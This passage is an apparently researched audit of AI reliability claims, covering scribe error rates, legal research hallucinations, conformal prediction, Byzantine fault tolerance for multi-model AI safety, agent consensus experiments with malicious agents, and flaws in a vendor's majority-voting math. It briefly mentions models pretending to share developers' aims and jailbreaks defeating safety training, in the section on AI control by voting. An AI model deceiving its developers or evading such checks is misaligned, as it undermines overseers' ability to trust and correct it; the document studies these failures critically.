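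The choice of grader can matter more than any of this. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that turn a consultation into a clinical note. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, most of them recorded with actors or taken from existing research collections. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two AI models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third model to break ties. This left 618 findings, and 31.3 percent of the notes had at least one.

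Fox and colleagues then reviewed the candidates from a fifth of the notes again, changing only the instruction to the reviewing model. Under a strict instruction to reject a finding whenever it could defensibly do so, the model confirmed 9.3 percent of the candidates. Under a lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0 percent. The share of these same notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28 to 97 percent, depending on the standard.

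Reviews by human doctors don't settle which standard is right. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed findings, which gives the strict standard some support. But the same doctor also judged nine out of nine rejected candidates to be genuine errors, so by that doctor's judgment the strict standard misses some. An independent clinician then judged all 16 items in another sample to be genuine, including four that the models had rejected. Fox and colleagues say they can't tell whether nearly everything flagged was a real error or whether clinicians tend to agree with flags.

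A comparison with human error rates is fair only if the same graders apply the same definitions to both. Pieces' 2023 release contrasts its rate of less than 0.1 percent with studies in which as many as 10 percent of patient records contained serious factual errors. Those studies counted errors of every origin in whole records, while Pieces counted only severe hallucinations in summaries. Fox and colleagues report that when Palm and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor, had raters answer the same question about both kinds of note, they found hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI's notes and 20 percent of the doctors'. Here the AI had the higher rate, and the gap was much smaller than the one Pieces advertised. This result shows how much a baseline depends on the grading, though it isn't evidence about Pieces' own product.

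The error rate also depends on which cases are tested. In Fox and colleagues' study, 43.4 percent of the notes on recorded British primary-care consultations had an error, compared with 13.5 percent of the notes on a small set of scenarios that one of the researchers had written. A vendor that tested only on short, tidy scenarios could report a third of the error rate without falsifying anything. Selection can also be less visible. In the Stanford trial, the 100 summaries with safety feedback came from 384 discharges, and if busy doctors skipped the feedback on complicated patients, those 100 would look safer than the full set.

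A software update changes the product, but the error rate on the website may stay the same. When Asgari and colleagues made their system extract a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note, major hallucinations rose to 25, from 4 in an earlier setup with the same number of consultations. A later rewrite of the instructions brought them down to 1. After changes like these, the count of clean outputs has to restart from zero.

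Here is a hypothetical error rate claim that an outsider could check: "Two doctors compared 300,000 discharge summaries, one per patient, with the full records. We drew the summaries at random from all our customers between January and June 2026, when they used version 4.2. None contained an invented statement that would have changed the patient's treatment." The Texas settlement requires Pieces to disclose a metric's definition and the method behind it, which would cover much of this information. A later section covers the evidence US law requires advertisers to have beforehand and the FTC's case against the company Workado.

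### "Hallucination-free" legal research

A very low error rate takes hundreds of thousands of cases to prove but can take very few to refute. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial AI tools that answer lawyers' legal questions. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had said in February 2024 that the technique behind Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

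The technique is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question, so that the model can answer from the documents instead of from memory. This helps, but the search may find a case from the wrong state or one that a later court overruled, and the model may misread a case even when the search finds the right one.

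Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test so that they couldn't drop any after seeing the answers. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and, for comparison, the general-purpose model GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

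The three legal tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65 percent of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42 percent of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. A tool with a true hallucination rate of 1 percent would produce about two hallucinations in 200 questions. Even the best tool produced more than 30, which is too many to explain by bad luck. If a tool had made no mistakes, the test would have shown only that its rate was probably below 1.5 percent.

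The other Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, again shows why the denominator matters. A tool that rarely answers can have a low error rate per question but a high one per answer. More than 60 percent of this tool's responses were incomplete, meaning that it refused to answer or gave no proper sources. It completed fewer than 40 percent, and at least 17 percent of all its responses were hallucinations, so more than two-fifths of the answers a lawyer could have used were wrong.

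LexisNexis can reasonably argue that its claim covers "linked legal citations", while the study measured whole answers. In one example, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, from the Supreme Court's *Casey* decision, as current law, although *Casey* was overruled in 2022. The researchers tried this question before the main test and left it out of the results. A link to *Casey* would lead to a genuine decision, so the citation could be real while the answer was wrong. LexisNexis promised that the links work, but many lawyers will have read this as a promise that the answers are right. Casetext's claim that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" isn't limited to citations, but the study did not test CoCounsel.

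Vendors can also fairly object to the choice of questions. Magesh and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses, so some of their questions were probably harder than a typical lawyer's. Another example, which they also ran before the main test, wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalized same-sex marriage. The study is therefore strong evidence that the rate isn't "nearly zero," but weaker evidence of what it would be in a law office. Its results also date from the first half of 2024, and the models behind such tools have improved a lot since then. A buyer in December 2026 should reuse the method and the definition of a hallucination, but measure the rate again.

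### Can a theorem replace the counting?

Because counting takes so much work, a theorem that gives an error rate from a modest number of graded cases is very appealing. Conformal prediction, introduced in the first section, provides such a theorem, and its proof is short enough to give here.

Suppose the developer has scored the right answers to 19 past questions and uses the worst score as the cutoff for the set of candidate answers. The right answer to a new question also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If the 20 questions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the worst score, so the new one has it with probability 1 in 20. Otherwise, its right answer falls within the cutoff and is included in the set, so coverage is at least 95 percent.

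The proof uses no facts about how the AI works or how good it is. This makes the guarantee widely applicable, but it also means that a useless model gets 95 percent coverage by returning enormous sets. A system that lists 40 possible diagnoses and includes the right one 95 percent of the time is not 95 percent accurate, so a buyer should ask for the average set size along with the coverage.

Nor does the theorem make very small error rates cheap. With n past cases and the worst score as the cutoff, the chance of a miss is at most 1/(n + 1), so a vendor that wants 1 in 100,000 needs 99,999 graded cases. That looks like a bargain next to the 300,000 from the rule of three. The difference arises because the theorem averages over all the batches that the vendor might have drawn. With one particular batch of 99,999 independent cases, the chance that the true miss rate ends up above 1 in 100,000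 is

(1 − 1/100,000)^99,999 ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the vendor needs about 300,000 cases, which is the rule of three again.

Coverage is also an average over users. A vendor can truthfully advertise a proved 95 percent when its system covers 99 percent of cases for 90 percent of its users and 59 percent for the rest (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%). That smaller group might be patients whose accent is rare in the software's data, or lawyers in a small state with few published decisions. If the vendor knows the groups in advance, it can set a separate cutoff for each one, and the same proof then gives 95 percent coverage within every group. This requires graded cases from every group, and small groups usually have the fewest.

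The assumption most likely to fail in use is exchangeability, because products get used on new kinds of cases. If a fifth of next year's cases are unlike anything in the batch, and the other four-fifths still have 95 percent coverage, overall coverage could be as low as 76 percent (0.8 × 95 percent). It won't always fall that far. Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak filter mostly kept working against unfamiliar attacks, but a change of computer settings was enough to break the coverage Doula and Mühlhäuser measured. The theorem can't be used to predict which of these will happen to a given product.

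A buyer can check whether coverage has dropped by grading a random sample of recent cases. Detecting a drop from 95 to 76 percent takes far fewer than 300,000 cases. In a sample of 100, a system with 95 percent coverage should miss about 5, while one with 76 percent coverage should miss about 24.

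## What does Byzantine fault tolerance promise, and do language models meet its conditions?

A vendor can run several AI models and act only on what they agree on, instead of proving that one model rarely fails. People who propose or sell such systems sometimes cite a theorem about Byzantine faults, which are failures in which a component may behave in any way at all. While a crashed computer stops responding, one with a Byzantine fault might send one component a message that a valve is open and another a message that it is closed.

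Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that if components exchange unsigned messages and up to f of them have Byzantine faults, the rest can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3f + 1 components in total. A system therefore needs four components to tolerate one faulty component, and seven to tolerate two. Lamport wrote in a note on the paper that its main purpose was to give the problem a new name, because a story attracts more attention than a bare problem.

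### Why three generals fail and four succeed

In the story, a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to the lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two requirements:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander gave.

A commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Under the second requirement, Lieutenant 1 must attack.

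Now suppose that the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so Lieutenant 1 must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks the first requirement. No rule can prevent this, because Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two situations apart.

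A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three versions received. In this table, each cell gives the commander's order first and the other lieutenants' reports after it:

| Traitor | Lieutenant 1 hears | Lieutenant 2 hears | Lieutenant 3 hears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 (the commander orders an attack) | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | (traitor) | Both loyal lieutenants attack |
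| The commander | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | retreat, attack, attack | All three lieutenants attack |

The bound for any number of traitors follows from the three-general case. Suppose a method let six generals cope with two traitors among them. Three generals could then each play two of the six, and so cope with one traitor among three, which is impossible. The same grouping rules out every total from three to 3f generals when f of them are traitors.

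Three generals can cope with one traitor if they sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, because two different orders signed by the commander prove that he is the traitor. But this solution needs a known limit on how long messages take. Systems on the internet often assume only that delays will eventually be bounded, and *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the minimum in that setting is again 3f + 1.

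If up to f of n components may be faulty, each component can wait for only n − f replies, since the other f may never come. But the missing replies may belong to correct components that are slow, and f of the replies that did arrive may come from faulty ones. For correct replies to outnumber faulty ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

### What the proof assumes

The version with unsigned messages rests on these assumptions:

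- At most f components are faulty. They may fail for any reason, and they may conspire.
- Every other component follows the algorithm exactly.
- Messages between correct components arrive unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent each one.
- A component can tell when an expected message has not come. In practice this requires a maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree.

Ordinary engineering, such as authenticated connections and time limits, can meet the last two assumptions for a language model as well as for any other program. The first two concern the components themselves and are much harder to establish for a language model.

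Lamport and colleagues also write that building a reliable machine by majority vote requires all the working processors to produce the same output from the same input. Conventional programs can usually do this. But two honest computers running the same language model may give different answers, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, so the number of correct components varies by chance and the guarantee holds only with some probability.

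An auditor also has to decide whether a model that follows the protocol but gives a wrong answer counts as faulty. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts such a model as Byzantine. Then f has to cover every model that might be wrong about the same question, and the theorem gives no way to know how many that is. If the auditor counts the model as correct instead, the limit of f is easier to believe, but the guarantee allows all the "correct" models to agree on something false.

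### Agreement on a wrong answer

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport et al., 1982) acknowledges that if an input device such as a radar is broken and reports nonsense, a solution can only "guarantee that all processors use the same input value". The processors will agree on where the missile is, but they will all be wrong. The paper therefore recommends using several radars.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also requires that a few traitors can't make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but it calls this condition "hard to formalize" and does not define a bad plan. It argues informally for majority voting instead. A few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice is clearly bad. This argument is sensible as long as the loyal generals are good judges. If they have all misread the same map, they can vote unanimously for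 a disastrous plan even when there are no traitors.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this to AI models that approve changes to computer systems. In its example, someone asks to upgrade an account from read-only access to write access. Several models inspect the same request and evidence. Each one identifies itself correctly, replies in time, and sends everyone the same vote. Enough of them approve, and the change breaches a security boundary the models were supposed to protect.

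He and Yu prove that such a case satisfies every rule of the protocol. Their proof assumes that no components are Byzantine and that enough honest ones approve a bad change. The protocol then works as designed, and all the components agree on the bad change. In the first section's terms, the specification is agreement, but the buyer wants a correct decision.

Copies of one model are more likely to fail together. Suppose a company runs four copies, enough to tolerate one fault, and the model misreads a certain phrase in permission requests. When the phrase appears, all four copies are wrong. With 100 copies, the system can tolerate 33 faults, but the phrase causes 100. He and Yu prove that the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance of the shared failure. If the phrase appears in one bad request in 1,000 and always leads the model to approve the request, at least one bad request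 in 1,000 gets through, whether the company runs four copies or 400.

The theorem allows the f faulty components to fail together and even collude, so *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) and some other papers are not quite right to say that it assumes independent failures. Independence matters because it gives a reason to believe that no more than f components will fail. An auditor should therefore ask the vendor how it arrived at its value of f.

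Using different models may help, but models with different names can still share weaknesses. Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that two recent preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failure. The next section covers how much such overlap weakens a majority vote.

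### The case for using it in AI safety

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI models side by side and acting only when enough of them agree. Their starting point is that nobody can yet make a single model reliable. People talk models out of their safety training, formal proofs don't scale to large models, and some models have pretended to share their developers' aims. So they assume that any model can fail and design the system around it.

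Byzantine fault tolerance is attractive because designers don't need to know why a model misbehaves. If one model out of four is compromised, the other three can refuse a dangerous command, whether the cause was a hack, a bug or deception. This also works against failures that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they affect only one model. Aerospace engineers already build machines this way. The Space Shuttle, for example, had four computers that ran in step and could outvote a faulty one.

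deVadoss and Artzt also see the problem of shared flaws. They write that if one flaw can flip more than f modules, "the guarantee is void", and they recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers. The Shuttle's four main computers all ran the same software, so NASA added a fifth with independently written software. They also concede that models with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and they present their method as an addition to alignment work, which tries to give models the right objectives in the first place.

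Their own examples show how hard the conditions are to meet. In one, five modules in a self-driving car classify an object on the road. Four classify it as a harmless plastic bag, one classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. This is the right result if the fifth module is wrong, but if it is the only one that is right, the vote has overruled the module that could have prevented a death.

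The designers could let any single module stop the car, but then one faulty module could stop it for no reason. deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off and suggest different thresholds for different actions. The theorem doesn't determine what those thresholds should be, because it doesn't account for how much worse it is to hit a person than to brake for a bag.

In another example, three instances of a model with "slightly different training or prompting" answer a user's question, and a checker compares the answers. Three components are too few to tolerate even one Byzantine fault, but this system may not need the theorem. If one trusted program collects all the answers, no instance can send different answers to different components, and 2f + 1 instances are enough for the correct ones to outnumber f faulty ones. The system is then an ordinary majority vote that relies on the trusted program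 and on most of the instances being right, and slightly different prompts are a weak reason to expect a correct majority.

Systems that work quite differently can therefore carry the label "Byzantine." *Framework for Multi-AI Orchestration via Task Arbitrage and Byzantine Consensus*, on Google's research website, describes a "byzantine consensus layer" that sends high-risk tasks to several different models. When their outputs conflict, another model may act as judge. This may well improve the answers, but if the judge makes the final decision, a faulty judge can make the whole system fail, however many other models it uses.

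Tolerating one fault also takes about four times the computing power of a single model, and exchanging messages adds time. This overhead may be acceptable for a spacecraft or a medical device, but deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that it could be impractical for very large models.

### Can models carry out the agreement themselves?

In a conventional system, ordinary code runs the agreement protocol. A developer can keep that code and use language models only to supply the answers. Many AI agents instead reach decisions by discussing them, so the models also have to handle the agreement process themselves. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether they can.

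In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on any one of those numbers. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

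In 600 runs with no faulty agents, the groups of four, eight or 16 agents succeeded only 41.6 percent of the time. The success rate was 46.6 percent for groups of four and 33.3 percent for groups of 16. Model size made a bigger difference than group size. Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent.

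The instructions also affected Qwen3-14B's success rate. It was 75.4 percent when they said that everyone was honest and 59.1 percent when they mentioned that malicious agents might be present, although there were no malicious agents in either case.

Berdoz and colleagues then combined eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four malicious ones. Even one malicious agent made the success rate collapse. The malicious agents were weaker than the theorem's traitors because they had to send everyone the same message. Most failed runs ran out of time, and groups rarely settled on an improper result. For a system that approves payments, a stall is much better than a wrong decision, but a car can't wait 50 rounds to decide whether to brake.

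These results don't contradict the theorem, which states that a suitable algorithm exists but doesn't guarantee that a group of agents will follow one. In the runs without faulty agents, a short program could have succeeded every time by having everyone adopt the lowest number in the first round. The agents didn't meet the second condition in the list above, that correct components follow the algorithm exactly, because nobody had given them an exact algorithm.

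Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether classical methods could repair this. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and a growing number of malicious agents that tried to pull the group toward high or low numbers. Under the theorem, agreement is achievable with up to seven malicious agents, since 15 + 7 = 22 = 3 × 7 + 1, but the agents often failed when the number was well below seven.

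The fix was a filter from the classical literature. If there are B malicious agents, a program sorts the numbers that each honest agent receives, deletes the B highest and the B lowest, and passes the rest to the model. The table shows, for each of three temperature settings, how often all the honest agents ended with the same number, with ten trials per cell.

| Temperature | 2 malicious, no filter | 2 malicious, filter | 4 malicious, no filter | 4 malicious, filter |
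|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Unfiltered groups with six malicious agents never reached agreement, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter worked even when it was set for more malicious agents than were present. When set for six, it produced agreement in all ten trials with none, two or four. This is useful because a real operator won't know the exact number.

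The improvement is large, but it isn't a guarantee. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The classical proof also requires both the filter and a fixed formula for choosing the next number, but here the model chose the number.

The attack was also easy to filter out, because the malicious agents pushed toward the extremes, which the filter deletes, and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas say that a subtler attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. They also found that the filter helped little on a network where agents could talk only to some of the others, because agents without the filter already did well there. The method needs answers that a program can sort, so it wouldn't work on medical summaries, which have no highest or lowest.

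Both experiments used models much smaller than the best ones on the market. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested six models from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families on a more realistic task, with no malicious agents. Four agents each knew one fact about the coming week and had to estimate how many workers a business would need in each of three roles. The group's decision was the median of their estimates. When the agents could explain their estimates to each other, 220 of 240 runs ended with all the agents' estimates close together and the decision within one worker of the right answer for every role.

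In a harder version, six agents held facts that included one contract described twice in different units and another that had since been canceled. When the agents could exchange explanations, the group's decision was right in 164 of 240 runs, but the agents still disagreed in 72 of those. Gao never asked them to agree, so disagreement was not a failure to follow instructions. When the agents could exchange only numbers, agreement was a poor sign of accuracy, because they agreed in 38 of 240 runs and were wrong in 37 of those.

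### A "consensus-verified" result

Chainlink makes software that supplies outside data to blockchains, including to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically. In its Chainlink Runtime Environment (CRE), several computers, called nodes, perform the same operation and compare results. Chainlink's documentation page *Consensus Computing in CRE* (undated) says that a Byzantine fault tolerant protocol combines the results and that "A single, consensus-verified result is returned to your workflow".

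Chainlink's *What Is the Verifiable AI Stack?* extends this to AI, claiming that the consensus mechanism "prevents manipulated or hallucinated AI outputs from executing flawed smart contract transactions". As evidence, it cites a project with 24 financial institutions and market operators on corporate actions (events such as dividends and mergers), in which AI models reached "nearly 100% data consensus agreement". That figure measures how often the models agreed, and the page does not report how often they were right. A disclaimer says that a language model wrote or substantially helped to write the text, which may contain errors.

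Chainlink documents some of the conditions elsewhere. Its *Avoiding Non-Determinism in Workflows* warns developers that language models give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, and that this "breaks consensus". It advises them to request structured output, such as a form with fixed fields, and to have the nodes agree on each field. This guidance is specific and useful, and it directly addresses the requirement that working components produce the same output.

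*Consensus Computing in CRE* is less clear about the permitted number of faults. It says that "the honest majority ensures the correct outcome", but the theorem requires more than a simple majority. With seven nodes, the theorem allows at most two faulty ones, so four honest nodes are not enough.

*Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper from the company, is more exact. The protocol requires that fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty, that nodes can authenticate each other, and that message delays are eventually bounded. The model doesn't cover software errors that take down the whole network at once, which the paper calls "a weakness of the model". The CRE documentation page doesn't name the protocol CRE uses, so a customer should ask whether these conditions apply to it.

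For AI outputs, the number of nodes may matter less than the number of models. Chainlink's *AI-Powered Prediction Market*, a demonstration last updated on 21 November 2025, sends a question to one model, Google's Gemini, which searches the web for an event's outcome. The demonstration calls the data that reaches the smart contract "consensus-approved". Chainlink labels it an unaudited educational example, so it may not resemble what customers run. But in a system built this way, the nodes can confirm only what Gemini answered. If Gemini relies on a false news story, the contract will pay the wrong people even if every node is honest.

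Byzantine fault tolerance can still guarantee that no single operator can change the result, if fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty and the rest process the same data identically. That is valuable to a bank that doesn't want to trust one operator. A bank worried about hallucinations needs to know how many different models answer each question, and how often they have all been wrong on the same question.

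## Does majority voting bring errors down to a few per million?

Lyzr sells software for building AI agents, including a "Six Sigma Agent" that takes a majority vote among several language models. Six Sigma is a manufacturing quality standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Lyzr's undated product page, *Achieving Reliable AI with Six Sigma*, describes a shift to "engineering systems that mathematically guarantee correct execution". The company's white paper, also undated, is subtitled "Achieving Zero-Error AI for Enterprise Operations". A Lyzr newsletter, *Towards Near Zero Error AI Systems*, more modestly describes workflows moving "toward near-zero errors". The theorems behind these claims are in a technical paper the company released in 2026.

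In this system, one capable model, the "Architect", splits a task into small steps. Five cheaper models answer each step separately, and a program accepts the majority answer. In the white paper's example, a customer disputes a bill, and one step compares an invoice price of $50 with a contract price of $40. Four of the five models answer that the company overcharged, so the system stores that answer as a verified fact and goes on to the refund. If the vote is 3-2, the system adds eight models, for a total of 13.

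### The formula and its assumptions

The theory is the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785. Suppose that each of n voters (an odd number) is wrong with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The chance that k particular voters are wrong and the rest are right is then p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). There are C(n, k) ways to pick those k voters. Adding up every case in which more than half are wrong gives

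P(wrong majority) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

For five voters who are each wrong 5 percent of the time, this is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 1,160 errors per million. A single voter would make 50,000.

The paper makes three assumptions:

- The voters' errors are independent.
- Each voter is wrong less than half the time. (Otherwise voting makes things worse.)
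- Wrong answers are diverse, so voters who are wrong seldom agree with each other.

Models that answer a question without seeing each other's answers may still not be statistically independent, because some questions are harder than others and this can strongly link their errors. Suppose every model is always right on 90 percent of steps and no better than a coin toss on the other 10 percent. Each model then has an error rate of 5 percent, as in the formula. But the majority of 13 coin tosses is itself a coin toss, so a vote among 13 models is also wrong on 5 percent of steps.

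### Recomputing the figures

The paper's results for models with an individual error rate of 5 percent don't match its own formula:

| Voters | Errors per million, as stated | Errors per million, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The last two mistakes make the product look worse than its theory predicts. They matter because 3.4 per million is the Six Sigma limit, so somebody seems to have entered the target in place of a result. The number of voters needed to reach the target also varies between documents. At an individual error rate of 1 percent, the formula requires seven voters, but the paper gives nine. At 10 percent, the formula requires 21, but the product page gives 23. These discrepancies are harmless if the assumptions hold, because extra voters then reduce errors further.

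The product page also gives the Six Sigma failure rate as "0.0000034 percent". The correct figure is 0.00034 percent. Lyzr wrote the proportion and added "percent", which makes the target 100 times stricter than it is.

Lyzr's cost table combines the price of five voters with the reliability of 13. It puts a case at $0.18 with voting and $0.88 with one expensive model, and lists the voting system's reliability as 99.9997 percent. According to the white paper, the expensive model costs 25 times as much as a cheap one, so $0.18 buys almost exactly five votes per step. By Lyzr's formula, five votes have an error rate of 1,160 per million, or 99.88 percent reliability. Correcting the table would still leave most of the saving, because calling in extra voters when needed adds only about 18 percent to the cost by the paper's estimate.

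The 99.9997 percent figure applies to a single step, but Lyzr uses it for a 50-step workflow. At 3.4 errors per million steps, about 170 in a million such workflows would contain an error, so the figure should be 99.983 percent, which would still be excellent. The slip is odd because both documents begin by explaining how small errors add up over many steps.

### When the voters' errors are linked

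The paper does consider linked errors. It measures them by error correlation, a number that is 0 when there is no linear link between two voters' errors and 1 when they always err together. For two voters with the same error rate p, the definition is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different developers. At a 5 percent error rate, even this small correlation raises the share of steps on which both models are wrong from 0.25 percent, the rate if their errors were independent, to 0.63 percent.

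Theorem 4 in the paper gives the error rate for voters with linked errors:

(1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × p

If the voters are all right or all wrong together on a share ρ of steps, the vote on those steps is wrong as often as a single voter, with probability p. On the remaining steps, the voters err independently. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the steps where they err together contribute an error rate of ρp = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million steps, however many voters there are.

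| Voters | Errors per million if independent | Errors per million at a correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,158 | 5,065 |
| 9 | 33 | 4,031 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 4,001 |

So the company's own theorem and measurement give an error rate more than 1,000 times the advertised one. At 4,000 errors per million steps, about 18 percent of 50-step workflows would contain at least one error.

The paper concludes instead that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. This comes from a mistake in the algebra. To keep the error rate below a target T, when independent voters would have an error rate of P, Theorem 4 requires

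ρ ≤ (T − P) / (p − P)

For 13 voters, the correlation limit is about 0.00005, and the reported correlation is about 1,700 times higher. The paper's formula has p − T in the numerator instead of T − P, which gives one minus the right answer. The result is how independent the voters have to be, but the paper labels it as how dependent they may be. Its worked example uses 11 voters, who would miss the target even with no correlation, because they would still make 5.8 errors per million.

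Even 4,000 errors per million may be too low. The paper tested the system with three models, so at least five of any 13 voters must be copies of the same model. It reports a correlation of 0.18 between repeated runs of one model. If the 13 votes are split as evenly as possible among the three models, the average correlation is about 0.11, and Theorem 4 gives about 5,400 errors per million.

Theorem 4 also isn't the upper limit the paper presents, because it describes only one of many ways errors can be linked. Thirteen voters with the same error rate and the same correlation of 0.08 could have exactly seven wrong together on 23,400 steps per million, producing a wrong majority each time. They could also never have more than three wrong at once, which would produce no wrong majorities. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) similarly proves that correlations between pairs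 of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. An auditor should treat the 4,000 figure as a reasonable illustration and ask the vendor how often the majority vote was wrong.

### The rule for accepting a vote

The figure for 13 voters applies only if 13 models vote, but Lyzr's system accepts a 5-0 or 4-1 result from the first five. The product page says that each step has "a simple, binary outcome like 'YES' or 'NO.'" Models that get a yes/no question wrong all give the same answer. The paper assumes that wrong answers are diverse, which would make accepting the early result fairly safe, because four mistaken models would give several different answers and form no majority.

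With independent errors at 5 percent, the chance that at least four of the first five are wrong is

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00003

or 30 per million. The system accepts these answers without calling the other eight models, so it exceeds the advertised rate about ninefold even if errors are perfectly independent.

The paper isn't entirely clear about when the system adds voters. The printed algorithm accepts any answer with at least 60 percent of the vote. Five votes on a yes/no question always give one side at least three, which is 60 percent, so a system that followed this algorithm would never add voters and would stay at 1,160 errors per million. Elsewhere in the paper, a 3-2 split does trigger more votes, and in one case study a 4-1 split does too.

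The reported number of contested votes is also higher than the theory predicts. If five voters err independently 5 percent of the time, at most 2.3 percent of steps can produce a split close enough to need more votes. The paper reports about 11 percent. The models may have been wrong more than 5 percent of the time. An individual error rate of about 12 percent would explain the splits, but then the 4-1 rule alone would let through more than 900 errors per million. Errors may also have clustered on hard or ambiguous steps, as in the coin-toss example, or the software may have counted differently worded right answers as disagreement. The wording explanation would be the least worrying, but the paper doesn't report enough to tell which explanation is right.

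Some parts of the system have no vote. The Architect writes the plan alone, and if it leaves out a step, 13 models can answer every remaining question correctly and the customer still gets the wrong refund. In the paper's version, a single model also picks the final wording from the winning group of answers.

### What Lyzr measured, and what it promises

The paper presents its error rates as results from three business uses: processing financial documents, routing customer support tickets and analyzing contracts. All three rates are 3.4 errors per million, which would be very unlikely if they had been measured on such different work. According to Appendix D, the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so they were calculated rather than measured. The paper calls the differences between its configurations statistically significant but doesn't give a number of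 trials. Showing a rate of 3.4 per million by testing would take about 880,000 trials without an error.

Lyzr acknowledges in the paper that voting can't correct systematic errors, in which all the models share the same bias, and that this may happen when they learned from similar data. It also reports that voting failed in its tests when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had, and says that people still need to oversee the system. On its product page, however, Lyzr tells customers that compliance workflows "can run without constant human oversight".

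Lyzr also offers $50,000 if a customer's agent "doesn't make it to production within 90 days", but the terms mention no error rate. The offer is for large companies that join a three-month pilot and agree to a case study or an annual contract if the pilot succeeds. Both sides define the outcomes that count as success at the start, so a customer could ask to include a maximum number of errors in a graded sample.

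The strongest claim this audit supports is that if 13 models each err on 5 percent of steps, independently of one another, and all 13 vote on every step, the majority will be wrong about once in a million steps. Whether anybody can build such a set of models is an empirical question that engineers were arguing about long before language models existed.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers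 told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

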